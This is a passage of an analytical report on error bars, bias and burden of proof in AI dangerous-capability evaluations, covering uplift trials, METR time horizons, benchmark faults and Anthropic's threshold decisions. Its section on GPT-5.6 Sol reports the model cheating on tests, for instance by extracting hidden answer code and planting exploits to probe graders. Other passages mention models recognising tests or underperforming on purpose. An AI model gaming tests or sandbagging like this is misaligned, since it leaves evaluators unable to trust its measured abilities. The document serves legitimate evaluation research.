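Uplift studies need even more resources because each attempt takes a person's time. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience tried to learn the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus and without being taught the techniques. Half had the internet, and the other half also had frontier AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. The trial ran for eight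 weeks in summer 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions per person, or nearly 24,000 scheduled laboratory hours across all participants.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI access might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it.

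Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But the tasks were much harder than expected, and at the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

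Most earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (Sorzano, Tabas-Madrid and colleagues, 2017) shows how imprecise estimates from such small samples are. If one of five subjects responds to a treatment, the 95% interval for the true response rate runs from 0.5% to 71.6%.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that uplift studies have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. It also recommends that researchers who find no significant difference test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, rather than only report that they found nothing. In Hong and colleagues' trial, researchers could test whether the data rule out a doubling of the success rate. If the true success rate were 6.6% in each group, a trial would need roughly 730 participants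 for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling, and nearly 1,300 for a 95% chance. The second figure is more than eight times the size of that trial, which Hong and colleagues describe as the largest of its kind.

### Pooling results across tasks

Hong and colleagues fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. The model assumes that the tasks have something in common, so each result gives some information about the other tasks, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that for a typical task of this kind, AI access multiplied the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

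People with AI also reached more of the tasks' intermediate steps in 21 of 22 cases. Counting these steps gives information that a count of completed tasks leaves out. Where few people complete a task, counting steps may be more useful than adding another hundred participants.

For the core sequence, pooling narrowed the interval from 0.24–2.62 to 0.69–2.35. Most of the improvement came at the lower end, but a proof-of-safety rule uses only the upper end, so pooling helps a developer less than the narrower interval suggests. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the model would stay restricted under a proof-of-safety rule and be released under a proof-of-danger rule, with or without pooling.

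The pooled figure also does not measure whether a novice can complete the whole sequence, which an attacker would have to do. A novice who gets better at growing cells may still be unable to finish. Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so a regulator relying on such an analysis should ask the developer to specify it before seeing the results.

### METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

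A test can also run out of suitable tasks. METR's main measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. To estimate the time horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's success rates on short and long tasks and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

In May 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite were 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

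If a policy required stronger safeguards at a time horizon of 40 hours, Mythos Preview would stay restricted under a rule requiring proof of safety, because its interval extends past 40 hours. Repeating METR's shorter tasks would do little to change this. METR would need more tasks that take people several days.

In January 2026, METR (2026) considerably narrowed its confidence intervals for recent models by enlarging its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take humans at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Before the change, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But each new task needs a human completion time for comparison, and METR gets most of these by paying professionals to do the tasks. If models keep improving quickly, the suite can become too easy again within months.

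Comparing two models is easier than measuring one precisely. METR (2026) notes that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so the error bars on the difference between two models are somewhat smaller than those on either model's score. A developer could use such a comparison to show that a new model is no more capable than one already on the market. That would be enough only if the older model was clearly below the threshold.

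### Stopping early

Developers can run fewer attempts by checking the results as they come in. With an ordinary confidence bound, repeated checks give a dangerous model extra chances to pass. A sequential test avoids this by setting the stopping rule in advance.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test. After each attempt, the testers calculate how likely the results so far would be if the model's success rate were at a safe level and if it were at the limit, then divide the first probability by the second. With a safe rate of 0.5% and a limit of 1%, each failure by the model raises this ratio by about half a percent, and each success halves it. The testers clear the model if the ratio reaches about 16, restrict it if the ratio falls to about a quarter, and otherwise keep testing. A model that never succeeds would pass after about 550 attempts, and each success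 would add about 140 attempts.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this method needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the model lacks the capability. In this example, testing a model with a true rate of 0.5% would take about 1,300 attempts on average, a third fewer than the 1,941 in the fixed test with the same error rates. Testing a model at the limit would take about 750.

These are averages, and an unlucky run of results could last longer than the fixed test. The plan should therefore set a maximum and keep enough different tasks ready to reach it. Stopping early may also save little calendar time, because testers usually run agents in parallel and can start all the attempts on the same day.

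### Testing many dangers at once

Developers test for several dangers, and each test adds a chance of error. If a model is exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. Bonferroni's method divides the 5% by the number of tests. For ten tests and a 1% limit, this raises the number of clean attempts needed on each test from 299 to 528. Simes's method, which is less strict, compares the strongest result with a tenth of the 5%, the next strongest with two tenths, and so on.

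A developer does not need to correct for multiple tests if it can release the model only after the model passes all ten. A model with a dangerous capability would have to pass the test for that capability, and it has at most a 5% chance of doing so. A correction makes sense if the developer wants to drop safeguards separately for each danger it has ruled out.

Requiring a model to pass every test makes safe models more likely to fail, though. A model with an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests has only an 11% chance of passing them all. If its true rate is half the limit on every test, it would need nearly 4,000 attempts per capability to have an 80% chance of passing all ten.

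When researchers start by assuming that there is no danger, corrections have the opposite effect and make it harder to show that a model helps attackers. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni's can hide real risks, and recommends reporting results with and without them.

### Better tests instead of bigger ones

The number of attempts matters less if each one reliably distinguishes dangerous models from safe ones. In Kaur's example, an expert team would break through a dangerous model's defences 90% of the time and a safe model's 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Testers would need about 4,400 random prompts to get the same evidence if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000 for the dangerous model and 1 in 2,000 for the safe one.

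A high success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. If a team breaks through 90% of dangerous models and 85% of safe ones, even five failed campaigns are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A campaign counts as one attempt, however many prompts it includes, because the team uses each answer to choose the next prompt. To repeat the test, a different team would have to start from scratch.

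Kaur suggests estimating the 90% figure by trying the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, but says that developers almost never report how often this succeeds. The estimate also has an error bar. If the 90% were exact, two failed campaigns would be enough for 95% confidence, since both would fail on a dangerous model only 1% of the time. If it came from 9 successes in 10 campaigns, the true rate could be as low as 61%, and the developer would need four failed campaigns. Four is still far fewer than 299 prompts, so better tests look like the most promising way to reduce the cost. But this approach fails if the new model behaves differently from the reference model, for example because it recognises the test.

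### Extrapolating to rare events

When a harm is too rare to observe, testers can try to estimate its rate from more common events. Suppose an attack requires four stages, and testers give the model 100 attempts at each stage from a prepared starting point. If it succeeds 5 times at each stage, an upper bound of 12.3% per stage keeps the overall confidence at 95%. Multiplying the four bounds gives an upper bound of about 1 in 4,400 for the whole attack. This method takes 400 attempts, while testing the whole attack directly would take about 13,000 attempts without a single success to reach the same bound.

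The calculation's accuracy depends on how well the attack is divided into stages. A model that completes the early stages itself may learn something useful that it wouldn't get from a prepared starting point. It could also find a route that skips a stage. Testers can check for these problems by running some complete attacks, but if success is extremely rare, those attacks will probably all fail whether or not the estimate is right.

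Extrapolating from a fitted curve, such as the bell curve in Levy and Perl's scheme, is even riskier. METR's curve could give the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, but METR doesn't publish that figure. An accurate estimate would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks or a different statistical method could change it substantially. A limit of one success in 10,000 is much further out on such a curve than the 99% point.

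## How much of the uncertainty error bars can capture

More attempts narrow an error bar by averaging out luck, but they don't correct a mistake that affects every attempt in the same way. Suppose the limit is 20% and a skilled attacker could get a model to complete 25% of a set of hacking tasks. The model should stay restricted, but the testers use poor tools and get only 10%. Under the proof-of-safety rule at 95% confidence, a longer test makes a wrong clearance more likely. With 20 attempts, the model has to fail every time to pass, which happens in 12% of tests. With 100 attempts, it can succeed up to 13 times and still pass, which happens in 88% of tests. With 1,000 attempts, it is almost certain to pass, because the error bar is now narrow and centered near 10%, well below the limit.

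Statisticians call this kind of error bias. In a capability evaluation, it can come from several places:

| Source of error | Effect on the apparent danger | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Better tools, prompts and training, larger budgets |
| Faulty tasks | Too low or too high | Inspecting the tasks and their graders |
| Scoring choices | Too low or too high | Reading the logs, comparing scoring rules |
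| Tasks unlike the real threat | Too low or too high | More realistic exercises |
| The step from capability to harm | Too low or too high | Data on attackers, defences and losses |

### Scoring and METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was wide because there were too few long tasks, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the main problem was cheating. METR (2026) reported in June that it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

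METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The top of the standard interval is eight times the bottom, but changing the scoring rule moves the estimate by a factor of more than 23. The standard interval is calculated for a single scoring rule, so both other estimates lie outside it. Under a proof-of-safety rule with a 60-hour limit, the model would pass if METR counts cheating as failure but would be restricted if METR discards the cheating attempts. Discarding them produces such a wide interval because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

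How to score cheating depends on what the test is for. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Counting it as success can overstate that ability, because a real software project has no hidden answer to extract. In a hacking test, though, finding an unintended way in may be the skill that worries people. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

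METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It reasoned from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so its safety argument relies partly on the developer's own numbers. OpenAI also had to approve the post, although METR says this didn't change any of its conclusions.

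### The same model with different software

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules without instructions. It doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much a score can depend on elicitation. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model run with two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its task. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

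The two scores also came from different reasoning-effort settings, but this explains little of the gap. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the second harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the second harness.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the two settings enabled. Under the official harness, the model had lost its private reasoning after every move and eventually its record of the oldest moves. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for GPT-6 Astra also suggest a similar effect.

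An error bar on the 62.7% would show how much the score might change if ARC Prize ran the Standard harness again. It wouldn't cover a switch to a different harness, so it's easy to mistakenly treat scores from different harnesses as comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press, including TNW itself, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

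ARC Prize has good reason to keep the Standard harness, since a ranking should test every model under the same conditions. But attackers choose their own software, so a developer testing a model against a danger threshold has to know how the model performs with the best harness an attacker could plausibly build.

### Faulty tasks in coding tests

A test can also give wrong results because its grader is faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug fixes in public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers inspected 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the inspected tasks, the grader rejected correct solutions because it required details that the instructions didn't mention, such as a particular function name. In another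 18.8%, it checked for features that the model hadn't been asked to build.

Running such a task 64 times doesn't help, because the grader rejects the right answer every time. But the repeats did show the engineers where to look.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the whole test, while the usual 95% interval for a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks extends only about 3.5 points either side. But the faults didn't lower every score by 16 points. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it checked had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, using knowledge of the software's later release notes in at least one.

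OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a human check classified 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, while software engineers classified 34.1% as broken. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%. If the engineers are right, 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so at least 14.4 percentage points of that score came from broken tasks. If the automated review is right, at least 7.7 points did.

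Some of those passes may be legitimate, since a strong model can guess what an overly strict grader requires. Others probably aren't, because some graders checked so little that incomplete solutions could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

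These are coding tests, but OpenAI says measurements like these inform its deployment and safety decisions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a grader that is too strict makes a model look safer than it is.

Inspecting the tasks can turn this kind of error into one that an error bar does cover. Suppose a model passes a safety test if the upper bound on its success rate is below 1%, and it just meets that limit by failing all 299 tasks. An inspector then finds that 15 of the tasks would have rejected any correct solution. The remaining 284 tasks give an upper bound of 1.05%, so the developer needs more tasks. This correction works less well if the faults are mostly in the hardest tasks, because the remaining tasks then provide little evidence about the model's most dangerous abilities.

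### Why a test gives a lower bound on ability

A model that breaks into a computer during a test has that ability, but if it fails, someone with better tools might still get it to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited only 5% of one type of memory bug in a security benchmark. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that newer models can also have much more ability than a test shows.

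This doesn't contradict the upper confidence bounds calculated earlier. An upper confidence bound limits the success rate testers would find if they repeated the same test forever with the same tools. The success rate with better tools can be higher.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, turn the argument into a mathematical model. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and take the highest level detected as the estimate. Call the model's true level *y*, the threshold *y*\*, and the sensitivity of the tests *r*. If *r* is the same at every level, the chance that the testers miss a model above the threshold is

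*e*<sup>−*r*(*y* − *y*\*)</sup>

Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the threshold is level 8. The testers will miss a model at level 10 about 37% of the time. A model has to reach level 14, six levels past the threshold, before they have about a 95% chance of catching it, and on average their estimate is about two levels too low. If they have no tests for the highest levels, *r* is zero there, and the gap between their estimate and the true level grows with each more capable model. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the money between tests near the current estimated frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They acknowledge that it is usually hard to put real numbers into their mathematical model.

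Their model assumes that a test never detects a danger the AI system doesn't pose. But cheating, loose graders and memorised solutions can all produce such false positives, so a score is a lower bound on ability only if somebody has checked that the successes are genuine. Missed dangers are harder to catch, because an AI system may recognise that someone is testing it or underperform on purpose.

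When elicitation is weak, better tools could overturn a decision to release a model whose upper confidence bound is below the threshold. But they will only strengthen the case for restricting a model whose lower bound is above the threshold, provided its successes are genuine.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that this problem may be avoidable when assessing misuse, because testers only need to find the abilities that attackers could draw out. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the chance to train it specifically for the dangerous task. But Barnett and Thiergart consider it extremely likely that current tests miss something important. They warn that testers lose most of their advantage if the model's parameters leak or the company publishes them.

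A developer could therefore plausibly show that amateurs with a limited budget can't use a model for a certain attack. Showing this for a government's hackers would be much harder. The problem is harder still for a model that might act on its own, because the model could use abilities that no tester managed to draw out.

### From capability to harm

Even a perfect measurement of ability leaves open how much harm a model would cause. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, try to calculate this for cyberattacks so that regulators can compare different companies' thresholds. For each type of attack, they multiply three numbers:

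expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would happen without AI and add up the results for ten types of attack. They then adjust the total for how widely the company releases the model.

The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock a company's computers and demand payment, assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 5,000 with it. At a 60% success rate and $4 million per success, the additional attacks cost $12 billion a year. Across all ten types, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year.

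The paper starts from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions. It sets the baseline figures for the ten types of attack so that they add up to $500 billion, and it cites no source for how much each kind of restricted access would reduce harm.

The 60% comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Anterola and colleagues also estimate this rate at 8.4% by multiplying the chances of success at each phase of an attack, most of them taken from an earlier study of ransomware. The exact 95% interval for 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The difference in method reduces the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. In an earlier evaluation, the model succeeded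 in 3 of 10 attempts, and the interval for that result, 7% to 65%, just includes 8.4%.

The test result has relatively little effect on the total. If a model never completed the simulated attack and the other assumptions stayed the same, the total would fall from $68 billion to about $50 billion. Moving the cost of cybercrime from one end of its interval to the other changes the total from about $14 billion to $136 billion. An error bar around the capability test would therefore cover only a small part of the uncertainty in the total.

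All of these totals exceed the $1 billion benchmark that the paper borrows from state laws, so Anterola and colleagues are confident only that public access would exceed it. Even this conclusion needs some caution, because the laws refer to damage from a single incident, while the paper adds up a year of mostly small crimes. The calculation also leaves out any benefit from defenders using AI.

The paper's proposed threshold doesn't rely on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all. To prevent a single lucky run from triggering the rule, the paper applies it only if the lower confidence bound on the success rate is above zero. But one success is enough to put the exact lower bound above zero (for 1 success in 10 attempts, it is 0.5%), so a single run can still trigger the rule. A model with a true success rate of 5% would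 trigger it 40% of the time with 10 attempts and 92% of the time with 50. The number of attempts, which the paper requires to be fixed in advance, therefore largely determines how strict the rule is.

Anterola and colleagues couldn't set any threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are no useful data on how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how much harm they do. No available test is at once hard enough for current models, validated by several groups and broad enough to cover the whole process. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest, but they are small, outsiders can't repeat them, and Anthropic reported the results without confidence intervals.

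Experts could estimate how much AI helps at each stage and put an interval around each estimate, but nobody could check those intervals against attacks that have never happened. The paper therefore only describes what a future threshold would need. One option is to simulate many scenarios from the experts' estimates and require safeguards if AI at least doubles an attack's chance of success at the 90th percentile of those simulations. Most of the increase would also have to come from the stages that currently hold attackers back.

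### Whether a biased interval is worse than none

Confidence intervals can mislead officials. A narrow interval around a biased score looks precise, and an official may take "95% confidence" to mean a 95% chance that the model is safe. In the example at the start of this section, the official would release a dangerous model 88% of the time after a test of 100 attempts.

But leaving out the interval wouldn't improve the testers' tools. An estimate of 10% reported without an interval would have the same bias, and readers would know less about the size of the test. Under a point-estimate rule, the model in the example would pass even more often, in more than 99% of tests with 100 attempts.

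Intervals also help people find bias. A critic who notices the gap between 60% and 8.4% can use an interval to check whether the test was simply too small. Here, the interval shows that chance probably doesn't explain the gap, so the critic can start looking at the method.

The criticism does affect how testers should spend their money. In the opening example, the sampling error after 100 attempts is already much smaller than the 15 points lost to poor tools. The testers would do better to build a stronger harness and repeat those 100 attempts than to run another 900.

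### Adding a margin for other errors

A regulator could keep the confidence bound for sampling error and add a separate margin for everything else. The developer would have to justify the margin with its own evidence. The EU's Code of Practice leaves the size of its safety margin open, and Barnett and Thiergart explain why it is hard to set. Safeguards have to cover more than the abilities a test has demonstrated, but nobody can be certain how much more. Barnett and Thiergart also consider the "safety buffers" in company policies poorly supported, because dangerous abilities may appear at the same time as the warning signs. Anthropic included such a buffer in its early policy and later abandoned it.

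Suppose the limit is a 20% success rate and the developer makes 100 attempts. The regulator multiplies the upper confidence bound by a factor for weak elicitation, and the model passes only if the result is still below 20%. The elicitation gains described above show how much depends on that factor:

| Source of the factor | Factor | Upper bound must be below | Successes allowed in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
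| No margin | 1 | 20% | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 1.6 | 12.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 | 2.9 | 6.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo on memory bugs | 14 | 1.4% | cannot pass |

With the largest factor, the developer would need at least 212 attempts without a single success. A large margin also makes safer models less likely to pass. A model that succeeds 5% of the time in the developer's test almost always passes without a margin, but passes 77% of the time with a factor of 1.6 and only 12% of the time with a factor of 2.9.

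None of these factors should be applied directly to another test. Puzzle games and memory bugs may respond to better software differently from a biology task, and no multiplier can correct a score that weak tools have reduced to zero. It is better to measure the gap on the test in question. An independent team could spend several weeks trying to beat the developer's score on a random sample of the tasks. The ratio of the two scores would give the factor, with its own error bar. Faulty tasks and disputed scoring need less guesswork, because the developer can inspect the tasks and calculate the bound under each reasonable scoring rule.

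The regulator should allow for uncertainty about how capability translates into harm when it sets the threshold, before testing. If the developer could make this allowance after testing, both might account for the same uncertainty, or each might assume the other had.

A margin like this would also give the developer a reason to test with its best tools from the start. The regulator could start with a large default factor and reduce it if the developer shows that better tools make little difference. Suppose the independent team makes enough attempts to show that the factor is no higher than 1.2. A model with 10 successes in 100 attempts, which would have stayed restricted under the default factor, would then pass, because 1.2 times its upper bound of 16.4% is just under 20%.

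## What developers did when tests were inconclusive

No regulator has yet set the size of such a margin, and developers have decided for themselves what to do with unclear results, under policies they wrote and can change. Their decisions are the best available evidence on whether a voluntary rule keeps the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic has the longest published record, starting with its first policy in September 2023.

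### The numeric tests of 2023 and 2024

In that policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. It placed its models in ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic defined those early signs as a 50% aggregate success rate on a set of tasks. If a model reached ASL-3 before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

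The 50% threshold was stricter than it looks because a model could reach it while failing most of its attempts. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it used five tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours, and counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. Three passes were enough to reach the threshold. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have a 77% chance of reaching it.

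Anthropic allowed for uncertainty with a buffer instead of an error bar. It measured a model's progress in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more computation. Anthropic meant its tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, and planned to repeat them after every fourfold increase. Suppose the danger starts at 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. A model that just misses the trigger at 99 units gets its next test at 396, before it becomes dangerous. But if the true buffer is only threefold, the danger starts at 300 and the next test comes too late.

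After a year, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It couldn't confidently predict the size of a buffer with its techniques, so it had used observations and rough forecasts. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is plausible if its models were still far below the thresholds. But nobody had measured the buffer that was supposed to allow for the uncertainty.

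The 2023 rule also gave Anthropic an incentive to use weak tests, as does any rule that clears a model unless it scores too high. If a model did score too high, Anthropic could still judge the test "overly conservative", write new tests, update the policy and resume training.

### The affirmative case

The October 2024 policy reversed the default by requiring Anthropic to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below each threshold (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic had to map the most likely and serious routes to harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills for them. It also had to show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources couldn't draw those skills out, and to forecast whether further training or elicitation would change the results before the next round of tests.

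If Anthropic couldn't make this case, it would act as though the model had passed the threshold. Doubt therefore counted against the model, as it does under a proof-of-safety rule. Anthropic had taken on a heavier burden of proof, but it had also made the standard of proof vaguer by setting no confidence level, and it still judged its own case.

### Claude Opus 4

The new default made a difference in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Perrigo called this the policy's "first real test" in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic had to decide whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons of mass destruction.

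Few developers had published the kind of evidence that Anthropic used. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* listed a trial for Anthropic and none for the six other developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Anthropic described the trial in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

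| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and one of 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, so the model would have passed under a rule based only on the point estimate. But Anthropic judged the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3".

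A confidence bound on the uplift would support that judgement. The size of the bound depends on what the ± figures mean, but a rough calculation gives these one-sided 95% upper bounds:

| If the ± is | Upper bound, Opus 4 | Upper bound, Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The spread of individual scores, with nine people per group | 3.4× | 2.3× |
| A 95% margin of error on the average | 4.0× | about 2.8× |
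| The standard error of the average | over 6× | over 4× |

Opus 4 fails the 2.8 limit under every interpretation. Sonnet 4, a smaller model Anthropic released at the same time, passes clearly only under the most favourable one.

Because the control group averaged 25%, even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times, which is below the upper limit. Anthropic also gave an alternative limit, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means the difference between the two averages, the largest possible value was 0.75. With this control group, a proof-of-danger rule based on these limits could never have restricted any model.

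The other tests gave mixed results:

- **Long virology tasks:** Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out ASL-3 and one above 80% as ruling it in. Scores in between called for further evaluation. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other.
- **Weapons knowledge:** Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions, well short of the limit of 27. Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.
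- **Virology questions with images:** Opus 4 passed the limit, the experts' average score of 22.1%. So did Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already released without ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic considered the test too easy to be informative.
- **Expert red-teaming:** Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

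Anthropic called its release of Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company hadn't determined whether the model needed these safeguards and might later turn them off. The safeguards included classifiers that block certain content about biological weapons, payments to outsiders who find jailbreaks, and limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems.

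The precaution took little time because Anthropic had decided, after launching its previous model, to prepare the safeguards before it knew whether the next model would need them. Anthropic expected the classifiers to require moderately more computation and block some legitimate requests in a narrow range of traffic.

Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4, which it released without ASL-3 safeguards. The model scored 55% and 63.5% on the two virology tasks, and both scores were in the range that called for more evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was still below the rule-in threshold. The uplift trial had also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable. Anthropic planned more testing but didn't expect it to change the decision. The decision may well have been right, since expert red-teamers found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. But under a strict proof-of-safety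 rule, Anthropic would have had to finish testing before release.

Anthropic also had trouble keeping its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objected that the policy in force in May 2025 still didn't publicly define ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the 2024 revision. By then, Anthropic had published a capability threshold for models that could substantially help state weapons programmes, but not the safeguards such models would need.

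Shortly before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which was about to apply for the first time. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to cover. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the rewrite

Another threshold in the 2025 policy was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. For Opus 4, Anthropic could rely partly on a staff survey, in which all the researchers agreed that the model fell short.

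In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Failing to rule it out would have required Anthropic to have ASL-3 security and make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 committing sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5. The report supplied some of the evidence that the threshold called for, though Anthropic didn't concede that the model had reached it.

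Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy, explaining that thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". On biological weapons, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials take so long that developers have better models by the time the results arrive. This delay also limits what the trial by Hong and colleagues can show about current models.

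Anthropic said it had responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for that. Its other two reasons for the rewrite were that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more dangerous models. To support the second, it cited a RAND report that described the highest level of security for model parameters as "currently not possible".

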